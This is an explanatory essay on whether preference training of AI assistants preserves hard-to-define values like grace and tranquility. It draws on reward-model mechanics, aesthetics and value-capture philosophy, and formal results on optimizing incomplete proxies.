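# Can Hard-to-Articulate Values Like Beauty and Tranquility Survive Optimization for Measurable Helpfulness?

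## What the question asks and how preference training works

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude respond the way they do largely because of preference learning. Developers collect judgments about which of two replies is better, then train the system to write more replies like the better ones. Most of those judgments are about helpfulness, meaning whether a reply does what the user asked, correctly and clearly. People also value things like beauty, tranquility and grace, which they can often recognize in a particular case but cannot fully define. The question is whether these values survive the training.

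Suppose a user asks for a condolence letter to a colleague whose father has died, and mentions that the father kept bees. Two possible replies both get the names right, offer sympathy and practical help, and fit on one page. One could be sent to anyone in mourning, while the other mentions the bees in a single plain, well-placed sentence and ends sooner than it has to. Most readers would prefer to receive the second, more graceful letter, but few could state the rule it follows. Similarly, two garden plans might both fit the plot and the budget and list plants that will live, but only one describes a garden where a person would want to sit. The user never mentioned grace or calm, so the assistant will write the better reply only if something in its training favors it.

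### Four properties of a value

People may be able to recognize a value in a particular case, compare cases by it, define it in words, or measure it. These abilities are separate, and people don't have them to the same degree for beauty as for tranquility.

Readers can recognize beauty in a letter within a minute because the beauty is in the text. Tranquility is harder to judge for raters, the people or stand-in models that compare outputs for training. Someone sitting in a garden can recognize its tranquility, but a rater reads only a plan of the garden. Calm in a conversation also builds over many turns, and raters normally judge only the final reply, as Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

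People can easily enough say which of two letters or two gardens is lovelier or calmer, but they find it harder to weigh beauty against something else, such as completeness. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that some pairs of options leave a "preferential gap", where a person prefers neither option but does not find them equally good either. There is some experimental support for this. In *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, Li (2026) cites two decision experiments in which about half the participants made choices that standard models of rational preference do not allow.

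Beauty is harder to define than tranquility. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list beauty, along with humor and health, among the "thick" evaluative concepts, which both describe and evaluate a thing. Thin concepts, such as "good" and "better", evaluate a thing but describe almost nothing about it. Tranquility involves quiet and an absence of hurry, but that description is incomplete, since it also fits a locked storeroom. Even a partial description of beauty tends to hold for only one genre.

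A sound meter can measure the decibels at the garden bench, which is part of tranquility. No instrument measures the beauty of a letter even that well, and text formulas do poorly even on plainer qualities. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, reanalyzed data in which 1,396 people first rated how much seven attributes of AI replies mattered to them, including creativity, fluency and factuality, and then scored 29,347 replies from 21 language models. The researchers built a text measure for each attribute. People who gave an attribute high priority favored replies from models that other participants had perceived as strong on it, but not replies that scored higher on its text measure. Their preference could partly reflect a general sense of quality, but it is consistent with readers noticing an attribute that a formula misses.

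Preference training only requires raters to recognize a value and compare responses by it. Nobody has to define the value or build a way to measure it, which is why the method looks promising for beauty in particular.

### From comparisons to a trained assistant

The modern procedure comes from work on video games and simulated robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which showed the better behavior. With about an hour of this feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, though it is unclear how anyone would write a formula to score one. Language models go through the same procedure, usually after a first round of training on example replies.

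**Raters compare outputs.** Companies seldom publish the instructions they give raters. The best public examples come from NVIDIA. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) collected judgments on more than 40,000 pairs of replies and printed its guidelines in full. Raters had to rank replies first by overall helpfulness, then by correctness and completeness, then by coherence and clarity. Length and complexity of language counted only as tie-breakers, and the criteria did not include beauty or grace.

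Raters could still reward the graceful letter in the overall rating, which was to cover "any other relevant quality consideration not captured yet" and whose top mark was for replies in keeping with the spirit of the request. A rater who thinks the spirit of a condolence letter is consolation could mark the graceful letter well above the plain one. But raters also had to justify each ranking in 10 to 50 words, without vague statements or phrases like "I think that", which is hard for someone who can sense the difference but not explain it. If the difference seemed minor or a matter of personal taste, they were to choose the label "slightly better". If the letters seemed tied, they were to pick the shorter one.

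Filtering can remove a faint preference before the reward model is trained. Suppose three raters compare the two letters, and two find the graceful one slightly better while one finds it slightly worse. Wang and colleagues averaged the scores (+1, +1 and −1) and rounded to the nearest whole number, which gives zero. They left pairs at zero out of reward model training. They also discarded pairs with wide disagreement, because they thought the task was too subjective or raters had missed something. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), the preceding dataset, excluded 10% of tasks for wide disagreement and another 22% of samples because the average came to zero. Dropping the pairs with wide disagreement was reasonable, since keeping them lowered the resulting model's accuracy from 93.7 to 92.7 on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. But that test covers chat,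 safety and reasoning, and a filter that helps there could easily remove the cases where taste was the only difference.

The 2024 data also include raters' written reasons for their choices. Wang and colleagues used a language model to sort these reasons and found that 63.7% discussed how informative the replies were and 38.0% discussed how well written they were. Only 5.9% mentioned any of ten stylistic qualities such as friendliness or charm, and 0.5% mentioned empathy. The researchers attribute this pattern to their instructions, which told raters to focus on substance. The figures suggest that raters seldom name grace as the reason for a choice, but they are weak evidence that raters ignore it. Few of the prompts would have called for consolation, "well written" may cover some of what a reader means by graceful, and people do not always know what influenced them.

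**Developers fit a reward model.** A reward model is a network, usually a language model with its last layer replaced, that takes a request and a reply and gives back one number. Developers fit it with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning pairwise contests into scores. If the replies A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, then

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

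Equal scores give A a 50% chance of winning. If A scores 1 point higher, its chance is about 73%, and at 2 points higher it is about 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points predicts who will win. Only the gaps matter, so a score of −15 is neither good nor bad on its own. Fitting adjusts the network to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. In the variant that worked best for Wang and colleagues in 2024, a pair marked "much better" counts three times as much as a pair marked "slightly better", so the slight preferences that survive the filter also have less influence.

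Suppose raters choose the graceful letter over an otherwise equal plain one 55% of the time, and choose a letter with every requested detail over one that omits a detail 90% of the time. The formula turns these rates into score gaps of 0.2 and 2.2. If the scores add up, a plain but complete letter beats a graceful letter with one omission by 2.0 points. Both qualities are on one scale, where including the detail counts eleven times as much as grace, although no rater stated that ratio.

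Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that a single score assumes people can always trade one value against another, which rules out preferential gaps, the cases where they can't. In practice, these gaps disappear during data collection. Christiano and colleagues let people mark two clips as incomparable but then left those pairs out, while Wang and colleagues gave raters no option to call two replies equally good, to discourage them from avoiding a choice.

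**Developers train the assistant to score higher.** The assistant writes replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. Unchecked, this can carry the assistant a long way from the text it started with, so developers subtract a penalty. In the standard form, which *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) sets out, training maximizes the average of

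$$r(x, y) - \beta \left( \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \right)$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y$ is the reply, $\pi$ is the assistant in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model it started from, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from that model. The penalty on a reply grows as the reply becomes more probable than it was under the starting model. This partly protects values that the score leaves out. The starting model learned from human writing, which contains graceful letters, and the penalty discourages changes that don't raise the score enough to offset it.

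The amount of protection depends on $\beta$. In the ideal solution, training multiplies each reply's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reply's reward, and rescales the results. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a reward gap of 0.2 in favor of the graceful letter makes it about seven times as likely, relative to the plain version, as it was before training. So a faint preference is enough when nothing competes with it. A gap of 2.0 in the other direction multiplies the odds against the graceful letter by nearly half a billion. Real training stops far short of the ideal solution, but it shifts the odds in the same direction.

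Wang and colleagues' 2025 paper includes a before-and-after example of the effect. The request was for a melody in the style of a folk tune, in a notation that uses letters for notes. The starting model wrote a tune and a few paragraphs of explanation. The trained model introduced a "simple, memorable, and possibly haunting" melody, gave a tutorial on the notation, supplied a tune in a minor key titled "Misty Morn", and explained it line by line. One example is not enough to judge which model writes more beautiful tunes, but most of the added length was instruction, as one would expect if raters reward informative replies.

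*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) describes a variant called direct preference optimization, which skips the separate reward model and trains the assistant directly on the preference pairs. Many developers also use AI models as raters, and according to Lambert, outsiders do not know how much the latest systems rely on human versus AI judgments. With either change, training still depends on what raters choose.

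### Proxies, and two expectations

A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what someone wants. A rater's choice is a proxy for the quality of the letter. The assistant is trained to raise the reward model's score, which is a proxy for the rater's choice.

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure of a goal tends to stop tracking it once people make the measure their target. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) give the example of BLEU, a common score for machine translation. Systems that optimize directly for BLEU produce degenerate output. The same could happen with ratings of assistants. Chen and colleagues found that features their participants were never asked about, such as length, formatting and the language of refusals, correlated with ratings at least as strongly as text measures of the attributes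 people said they cared about.

Two rival expectations follow. The optimistic one is that comparisons capture qualities nobody can define. Leike and colleagues note that machine learning can learn fuzzy concepts, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs, from enough labeled examples, and they assume it can learn the fuzzy concepts in people's intentions the same way. They also assume that for many tasks judging a result is easier than producing it, though they do not promise that the approach will work. In *Lecture 8* of a course on the method, Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish and asks which is better. People can answer without a theory of poetry, and developers turn to preferences for questions like this, which have no right answer to check against. On this view, the grace of the graceful letter will survive training if enough raters choose it.

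A pessimist would expect training to sacrifice whatever raters seldom reward. Grace rarely decides a comparison, the filters remove many of the pairs where it would have, and what remains is combined into a single score with competing qualities that raters reward all the time. Theorems on unmeasured features give conditions under which such a loss must occur, and philosophers describe a human counterpart, value capture, in which a person adopts a simple metric in place of a richer value. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting new comparisons during training kept their systems from exploiting flaws in the learned reward. Here, that would help only if raters noticed the loss of grace and marked it down.

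Both expectations could be right about different cases. If a graceful letter is also complete and clear, its grace doesn't conflict with anything else raters want, so a slight but consistent preference for grace should be enough to preserve it. The garden's calm is more likely to be lost, because raters can hardly see it but can easily see a longer list of plants.

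## Whether a value must be put into words before it can be learned

Long before AI assistants existed, philosophers observed that people use words such as "graceful" and "serene" well without being able to say what makes them apply. The optimistic expectation rests on this observation.

### Grace without a definition

In *Aesthetic Concepts*, Sibley (1959) separated two kinds of remark about a work of art. Anyone with normal eyes and intelligence can say that a painting uses pale blues or that a novel has many characters. Saying that a painting is serene or a line graceful takes taste, by which Sibley meant an ability to notice things, not a personal liking. He argued that no list of plainly observable features guarantees that an aesthetic word applies. Someone can describe a vase as pale pink, slightly curving and lightly mottled, and add as many such details as they like, but a listener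 who hasn't seen it can still wonder whether it is delicate.

Many ordinary words lack strict definitions, so the claim has to be stronger than that. Sibley contrasts aesthetic words with "intelligent". Nobody can list everything that makes a person intelligent, but each item on the list, such as playing chess well, counts only in favor, and enough of them together show that a person is intelligent. But a regular meter can give one poem its strength and make another monotonous. The pale colors and slim lines typical of delicate things are also typical of insipid ones. Brevity and a single concrete detail help make the condolence letter about the beekeeper graceful, but another letter with both could be curt. Sibley also denied that a longer list or a finer vocabulary would help, because the aesthetic quality depends on the exact combination of features.

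He allowed some exceptions. A rule can exclude a quality, as a painting made only of pale pastels cannot be garish. In a few cases a rule even seems to count in favor of a quality, as when thinner glass is more delicate, other things being equal. A guideline for condolence letters could likewise forbid exclamation marks and sales pitches, but a letter with nothing forbidden in it may still be lifeless.

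In *The Tacit Dimension*, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi made a broader claim about knowledge: "we can know more than we can tell." A cyclist keeps her balance without knowing how. We can recognize a friend's face at a glance, though any description of it would fit millions of other people. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) also cites an experiment in which psychologists briefly showed people nonsense syllables and followed some of them with an electric shock. The subjects came to anticipate the shock at the right syllables, but when asked which ones those were, they named the wrong ones. So people can learn to tell things apart without being able to say correctly what they are responding to. The experiment is weaker evidence that such knowledge can't be put into words, since the syllables were easy to observe once someone had identified them.

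Polanyi's explanation is that we rely on the parts of a thing while attending to the whole, and lose sight of the whole when we turn to the parts. For example, if we repeat the word "table" twenty times while listening to its sound, it will stop seeming to mean anything. If he is right, raters who must explain their choices may judge worse than raters who simply choose, a possibility psychologists have tested in experiments. But Polanyi also thought that studying the features of a face separately can deepen our understanding of it, provided we then look at the face as a whole again.

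### What comparisons can teach

The hopeful inference is that comparisons can teach qualities that people recognize in a graceful letter but can't define well enough to put into written rules.

Sibley described a man with no taste who wants to hide this, so he observes which things other people call delicate and generalizes from them. By induction and intelligent guessing he often says the right thing, but a slight change in an object can make his judgment wrong, and he has no way to notice. A reward model is in a similar position. If it judged as he does, it would score ordinary letters accurately and misjudge unusual ones. Training would make the problem worse, because it pushes the assistant toward whatever scores highest, including letters that score highly by mistake.

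It is less clear that a reward model has to be like Sibley's man. He worked from general rules, whereas a reward model takes in the whole text, and Sibley agreed that a thing's aesthetic qualities depend on its ordinary features. His thesis doesn't rule out a network that maps exact wordings to the verdicts of sensitive readers without containing any rule a person could state. The story suggests a way to test whether a particular network does this, which is to change one sentence of a graceful letter enough for readers to mind and see whether the model's score drops too.

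The inference also depends on the comparisons. Polanyi pointed out that when we teach a word by pointing at examples, we leave a gap that the learner has to bridge. A comparison is a sparse kind of pointing. When a rater picks the letter that mentions the bees, the choice could be due to its grace, its brevity or the bees. Suppose, simplifying a good deal, that a letter's score is a weighted sum of its grace $g$ and its completeness $c$. Then the gap between two letters is

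$$r_A - r_B = w_g\,(g_A - g_B) + w_c\,(c_A - c_B)$$

where $w_g$ and $w_c$ are the weights that training has to find. If the two letters are equally graceful, or equally graceless, the first term is zero, and the comparison carries no information about $w_g$ however many raters make it. And if the more graceful letter is always the shorter one as well, no amount of data can separate a taste for grace from a taste for brevity. Raters can teach grace only through pairs in which grace varies and the other attractions don't vary along with it.

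Raters also have to notice the quality they are judging. Sibley thought that almost everyone has some taste but that few people have a sensitivity both wide and refined. He thought most of us respond first to what is striking, such as roses before grass, or autumn colors before the subdued tints of winter. He offered this as common observation, without data. If it holds for raters working quickly, they will tend to reward the showy letter over the quiet one, which is worse for tranquility than for beauty. What raters are shown also matters. Polanyi recalls that the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated over photographs of his suspected accomplice, Gold, and recognized him only in a film of him walking about. A rater judging a garden from a plan is in much the same position as Fuchs with the photographs.

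Finally, raters have to base their choice on what they notice. A rater may see that one letter is more graceful and still choose the more complete one, because the guidelines put completeness first. Collecting more data under the same guidelines would not correct this.

People learn to recognize aesthetic qualities from more than comparisons. In Sibley's account, critics help others see a quality by pointing to a line, trying a metaphor, comparing the work with another, repeating themselves and gesturing. Parents teach children aesthetic words in the same way. A reward model gets none of this from a rater's click, but the language model it is built on has already been trained on a great deal of such talk. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that language models, by imitating human text, come to approximate the meaning of many evaluative words, though they doubt that this is enough for careful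 reasoning with them. A model may therefore be able to learn what beauty is without a definition, though it may need a lot of text in which people discuss it. Preference training would then be easier, because it would only have to favor a distinction that the model already represents.

### When the measure takes over

People can recognize a value and still stop acting on it once they have a convenient measure. Nguyen (2024) calls this process "value capture." An agent starts with values that are rich, subtle or still forming. The agent's surroundings, often an institution, supply an explicit, simplified version of those values, which the agent adopts unmodified and which comes to dominate the agent's reasoning. Nguyen's opening example is a couple on a European vacation who turned down the opera because it would not add enough steps to their Fitbit counts. Nguyen doubts that they ever decided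 that steps mattered more than art.

In a variant called application capture, people keep the old words but use the measure to decide how to apply them. An academic still professes to care about wisdom but judges each article by its citations. A developer could likewise sincerely want an assistant to write beautifully but judge each new version by how often raters prefer it.

Nguyen draws on the historian Theodore Porter to explain why measures leave so much out. The English once measured land in hides. A hide was enough land to support an average family, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor ground. Hides were fairer than acres for a king who wanted to reward his soldiers equally, but only people who knew the land could say how big a hide was. A distant official can administer acres because the measure leaves out everything that takes local knowledge to judge. This makes the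 acre portable, and a student's grade is portable in the same way, unlike a teacher's written comments.

Guidelines for raters come under the same pressure, since many people with different backgrounds have to apply them in the same way. This can happen even when nobody imposes a crude target. In a lightly fictionalized case from Nguyen's university, humanities professors defending their departments agreed on targets for faculty numbers and diversity. Nguyen would have liked to include creative work, but the group had no measure of creativity that a changing set of representatives could track over the years.

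The argument needs adjustment before it applies to AI. Nguyen's definition concerns people and groups who start with richer values, so it fits developers, raters and users better than it fits a network trained on a score from the beginning. A preference is also a richer measure than a step count, because raters can respond to things that no guideline names. But pooling their choices into one score still removes much of the context that makes a letter right or wrong, such as how well the writer knew the dead man.

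Nguyen exempts proxies that people use "under full reflective control". Someone who wants to feel less stiff might count steps for a few months, then ask whether their body feels better, and change or drop the count if it doesn't. For an assistant, this control requires a person who reads the letters as well as the scores and has the authority to change the data or stop the training when the letters get worse. The training algorithm cannot do this, because it only raises the score it is given. So the exemption covers a developer only while someone there keeps the richer value in mind, which is hard to sustain. Nguyen has heard many people say that they bought a Fitbit for their health and found years later that they had forgotten about health. Warnings don't reliably help either. The United Nations published its Human Development Index with a long report calling the ranking a gross oversimplification,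 and governments pursued the ranking anyway.

Nguyen thinks a precise, shared target is worth its drawbacks when the goal is to cut carbon emissions or raise vaccination rates. But Nguyen argues that it isn't worth them in our aesthetic lives, because people need to adjust aesthetic values to themselves by living with them. As a rock climber, Nguyen was miserable while chasing higher difficulty grades and flourished after switching to climbs that allowed elegant movement. A single reward model that scores letters for everybody leaves little room for that kind of adjustment.

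### What a recorded preference leaves out

Imagine that two raters choose the letter about the bees, one for its grace and the other for its brevity. The dataset records both choices identically. This problem is central to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' case against treating preferences as a representation of values. People construct preferences from reasons, but a record of the preference keeps only the ordering. If the family then asks for a ten-minute eulogy, grace still matters but brevity no longer does, and the two recorded choices give a model no basis for carrying over one reason and not the other.

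On one account, a decision has three stages: a person evaluates the options under separate concepts, weighs these evaluations against each other where possible, and then decides. Comparison data record only the decision. Researchers who work on thick models of value want to train AI systems on more of the process.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also concede two good points to defenders of reward models. A reward function is compact, whereas a complete list of someone's comparisons would be enormous and give almost no guidance in a new situation. And in narrow settings such as buying groceries or planning a trip, people readily trade one value against another, so a single score can represent what they want. A single score can be misleading for a condolence letter, even if the task seems similarly narrow, because raters usually judge how well a reply follows its instructions, and a letter can do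 that very well without being a good letter to receive.

### Options that are on a par

In *Human in the Loop!*, the Oxford philosopher Ruth Chang rejects the common assumption that if two things are comparable, one must be better than, worse than or equal to the other. She adds a fourth possibility, that they are "on a par". Two things are on a par when each is better in some respects and they are similar in overall value, but neither is better overall and they are not equal. Her examples include the choice between becoming a physician and becoming an architect.

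The usual argument for parity uses a small improvement. A reader might compare a spare, graceful letter A with a long, warm letter B full of memories and find neither better. Fixing one clumsy word in A makes a slightly better letter, A+. If A and B were exactly equal, A+ would be better than B, but many readers would say it isn't and that the choice is as hard as before. No single score can represent these judgments, because $r_A = r_B$ and $r_{A+} > r_A$ together imply $r_{A+} > r_B$.

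A skeptic will say that the reader is just uncertain, or that "better letter" is vague. Chang replies that, as far as the options themselves are concerned, uncertainty and vagueness always permit a coin toss, while a hard choice never does. That is more persuasive for careers than for letters, where tossing a coin between two good drafts seems harmless. But forced choices distort the reward model whichever explanation is right. Suppose raters split evenly between A and B, split evenly between A+ and B, and choose A+ over A 80% of the time. With equal numbers of each comparison, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores put A+ about 0.42 above B and A about 0.42 below it. The fitted model predicts that 60% of raters prefer A+ to B and that 60% prefer B to A, although the raters had neither preference. With the penalty strength $\beta$ at 0.1, ideal training would multiply the probability of A+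 relative to B by more than sixty. No single user loses much, since either letter would console. Over many users, though, a good kind of letter would nearly disappear, even though no rater wanted that.

*Why Aesthetic Value Judgements Cannot Be Justified* (2009) is more skeptical than Chang. It starts from Sibley and argues that aesthetic qualities are incommensurable even between very similar works, so our comparative judgments of them have no rational basis. Preference learning could still work if this is right, because it only needs verdicts regular enough to predict, whether or not they are justified. But it would then be learning which letter raters pick, with no assurance that it is the better one.

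The education writer Stephen Downes replies to Chang that AI does not assume a decision has only two possibilities, because deep learning systems, like people, weigh many complex ones. That fairly describes what happens inside a network, but a reward model still outputs one number, and one number can only be greater than, less than or equal to another. The assistant is less restricted, since it can write that two drafts are good in different ways and let the user choose.

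Chang wants something close to that. In *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview with Oxford's student newspaper, Cherwell, she says that fixing alignment requires models to recognize hard choices and present them to people, and she concedes that this will be expensive. A person facing such a choice can commit to one option and thereby give herself a new reason for it. The colleague writing the letter might decide that he wants to speak plainly to his friend. Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* reports Chang's view, from a 2025 talk, that a machine can predict such a commitment but cannot make it for the person.

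Letting the user choose works for two drafts of a letter, but less well for a garden plan with hundreds of small decisions, because a user who had to make them all would hardly need the assistant. Kangyu Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that keeping a human in the loop is not enough in many settings, and that agents built to optimize several objectives at once cannot identify incommensurable options.

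An assistant has to choose what to write, just as a person with two drafts on a par sends only one. A defender of preference learning can therefore accept most of the argument above and still answer that any system that produces one letter has in effect ranked it first. But developers don't have to record an arbitrary choice as a preference and train on it. They could let raters mark two letters as good in different ways, and then train the assistant to keep writing both kinds. Discarding such pairs would also avoid inventing a preference, but it would lose the information that both letters were good. The drawback of the extra label is that some raters will use it to avoid comparisons they could have made.

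## What mathematical models predict when one value goes unmeasured

Training on forced choices produces a single score, in which a gain in one quality can offset a loss in another. Simple mathematical models show what heavy optimization does to a quality that counts for little in the score, and to one that the score omits. Nobody has measured the quantities in these models for a real assistant, so we cannot use them to estimate how much beauty training removes, but they do show which assumptions lead to its loss.

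### When raters seldom reward beauty

Suppose raters compare garden plans. They pick the more helpful plan 88% of the time when two plans differ mainly in helpfulness, and the more beautiful plan 55% of the time when they differ mainly in beauty. The Bradley-Terry formula turns these rates into score gaps of about 2.0 and 0.2. If one unit of each quality is the usual difference between two plans, one unit of helpfulness raises the score as much as ten units of beauty.

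This exchange rate may be a poor guide to what raters think beauty is worth, because very different groups of raters would produce the same 55%. Perhaps everyone cares about beauty a little and chooses somewhat erratically. Perhaps one rater in ten notices beauty and always rewards it, while the other nine choose at random, which gives 10% plus 45%. Or perhaps everyone cares a great deal but they disagree, so that 55% love the clipped hedges and 45% can't stand them. The small weight reflects a low value only in the first case. In the second it reflects inattention, and better raters would change it.

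*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects raters' choices but is not given to the reward model, such as who the rater was or which instructions they followed. The paper proves that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to such data ranks outputs by their Borda count, the average probability that an output wins against the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data, random pairings and a model flexible enough to assign any scores.

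Borda count ranks options by how often people prefer them, regardless of how strongly. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a college admissions chatbot learns to say less about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, because most of its users have high incomes and prefer other content. Suppose, for illustration, that including the information takes away 1 unit of value from each high-income user and gives each low-income user 10. If 80% of users have high incomes, including it adds an average of 1.2 units per user, but it loses 80% of comparisons. A calm garden could lose in the same way if calm matters enormously to a few people and the rest mildly prefer more flowers. The bias can also favor beauty, when a majority who mildly like it outvote a minority who strongly dislike it.

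Whatever the reason for a small weight, training acts on it. The consequences are easiest to see by starting with a weight of zero.

### When the score leaves beauty out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the state of the world as a list of numbers, one for each feature that people care about. For a garden, these might be the number of plants, the ease of upkeep and the tranquility. More of each feature is better, other things being equal. Each feature also has a minimum possible value. A cost function rises with every feature, and a state is feasible only if its cost stays within a limit, which represents scarce money, space or attention. True utility depends on all the features, while the proxy depends on only some of them. Optimization moves through feasible states until the proxy reaches its maximum.

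Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if this process settles on a final state, every feature missing from the proxy is at its lower bound there. Suppose the proxy ignores tranquility, and the final garden still has any tranquility above the minimum. Removing a little of it, say by giving up part of the empty lawn around the bench, leaves the proxy unchanged and frees some space. Planting that space raises the proxy, so the supposed final state did not have the highest possible proxy. Tranquility is lost even if nobody dislikes it, as long as it uses resources that something in the proxy could use.

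Their example is a system that ranks online content and has four features: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can total at most 100. The best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the proxy counts only revenue and engagement quality, and the other two can fall to zero, optimization ends with about 7.1 of each counted feature, for a total of 14.1. In a simulation that started with high diversity and well-being, true utility rose, leveled off and then fell below its starting point, whichever two features the proxy counted.

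Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, reduces the model to two features, happiness $x$ and beauty $y$. True utility is $x + y$, neither feature can fall below zero, and the limit is

$$2^x + 2^y \le 20$$

so each further unit of a feature costs twice as much as the one before. The best feasible state is about (3.32, 3.32), which is worth 6.64. Now suppose that beauty is hard to measure and the proxy is happiness alone. The table follows one possible path from a start at (3, 3).

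| Happiness | Beauty | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 4.17 | 1.00 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

The first step uses up spare capacity, so happiness rises without any loss of beauty. After that, each gain in happiness requires a cut in beauty, and each further unit of beauty given up adds less happiness. The first unit adds 0.42 units of happiness, and the last adds only 0.08. Optimization still makes that last trade because the proxy includes the gain in happiness but not the loss of beauty.

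A small weight on beauty does better than no weight. With the ten-to-one exchange rate from the garden ratings, the proxy would be $x + 0.1y$. Its maximum is at about (4.18, 0.86), where true utility is 5.05 and beauty is roughly a quarter of its level in the best state. But in this example, any weight below 1/19 leaves no beauty. If the more beautiful plan won 52% of comparisons instead of 55%, the weight on beauty would be about 0.04, and full optimization would remove all the beauty even though raters favored it on average.

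The small weight preserves some beauty only because the limit is curved, so the first bit of beauty requires giving up very little happiness. Under a straight-line limit such as $x + y \le 6.64$, each unit of beauty displaces a unit of happiness, and optimizing a proxy that gives beauty a tenth the weight of happiness leaves no beauty. If true utility is $x + y$, people lose nothing overall because they gain as much happiness as they lose beauty, but they do lose if they want some of both. Gardens probably have curved limits, at least at the start, since moving a bench into the shade sacrifices almost nothing, while removing the vegetable beds to make a quiet lawn sacrifices a lot.

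Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, prove a more general result about proxies that count every feature but trade them off at the wrong rates. The frontier is the set of states where raising one feature means lowering another. For every point on it, including the one people like least, some proxy of this kind leads there. In their example, an agent running a restaurant cares about both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, but still sacrifices satisfaction completely. A value can therefore be lost even when the score gives it positive weight. The theorem establishes only that such proxies exist, and Cross and colleagues stress that they have not shown how likely training is to produce one.

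### Whether people end up worse off

Reducing an omitted feature to its minimum is not always harmful. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that the result "may not even be suboptimal". In Neth's example, a person who starts at (2, 2) has a true utility of 4. Optimizing happiness alone removes all the beauty but raises true utility to 4.25. Similarly, if an assistant starts out as a clumsy writer, helpfulness training might make its letters better overall but less graceful.

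Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use a condition that Neth calls Compactness to identify when harm is certain. Ignoring the lower bounds on features, the states that satisfy the cost limit and have at least a given level of true utility must form a closed and bounded set, whatever that level is. Loosely, any large enough change to the world must be either impossible or bad. When the condition holds, optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually pushes true utility below any given level, provided that an omitted feature has a low enough lower bound.

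Neth thinks this condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the lower bound may not be low enough. The happiness and beauty example satisfies Compactness, but the person who starts at (2, 2) gains because beauty cannot fall below zero. If beauty could fall to −10, with gardens that were hideous and not just plain, optimizing the same proxy would lead to a true utility of about −5.7.

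Compactness is too strong a condition because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit. Suppose we replace $x + y$ with an S-shaped function of $x + y$ that always lies between 0 and 1. Every feasible state now has a utility above zero, and those states extend without end, so Compactness fails. But the best state is still (3.32, 3.32), and optimizing happiness still ends at (4.25, 0), so Compactness cannot explain the failure.

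Neth proposes two replacements. Minimal Balance requires that in every feasible state where true utility is highest, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum. If this holds, full optimization cannot reach the best state, because it drives all the omitted features to their minimums. Actual Balance requires that some omitted feature starts above its minimum, and that every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the starting state. If this holds, full optimization leaves people worse off than doing nothing. In the example, Minimal Balance holds from any starting point, while Actual Balance holds at (3, 3) but fails at (2, 2).

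These conditions also require less precision about value. Minimal Balance requires only a best state, and Actual Balance requires only an ordering of states, which can have gaps. This matters for goods like beauty. If Chang is right, many pairs of gardens are on a par, so no exact utility function describes them. Actual Balance can still hold as long as every garden stripped of beauty is definitely worse than the present one.

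Whether it holds depends on the task. A condolence letter with no grace, however informative, is probably worse than an ordinary one that leaves something out. A recipe conversion or a bug report loses little without grace. So an assistant that gave up grace everywhere could improve on most tasks and get worse at the few where grace matters most, and an average over all tasks might not reveal the decline.

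Neth also measures the loss in two ways. Ideal proxy loss is the utility of the best state minus that of the final state, which in the example is 6.64 minus 4.25, or about 2.4. Actual proxy loss is the utility of the starting state minus that of the final state. It is 1.75 for a start at (3, 3) and −0.25, a small gain, for a start at (2, 2). Measuring beauty properly and optimizing the true utility is better than optimizing happiness alone if doing so uses up less utility than the ideal loss of 2.4, even for the person whom the proxy has made better off.

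Neth thinks these results help explain why value capture, the process Nguyen describes, so often turns out badly. But the results concern the endpoint of optimization and don't show how quickly the damage occurs.

### Rewarding only the measurable work

Economists reached a related conclusion about pay three decades earlier. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) study a worker who divides attention between tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. They begin with the dispute over paying teachers based on students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing to teach what the tests covered.

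In one of Holmstrom and Milgrom's models, a homeowner hires a contractor and can measure whether the work is on time, but not courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. The contractor enjoys a certain amount of work and doesn't mind how it is divided between speed and care. On a fixed wage, the contractor does that amount and divides it as the homeowner asks. With any bonus for punctuality, an hour spent on speed pays more than an hour spent on care, so the contractor puts all the attention into speed. In the model, a job done with no care at all is worthless to the homeowner, so the best contract contains no bonus, even though punctuality is valuable and easy to measure.

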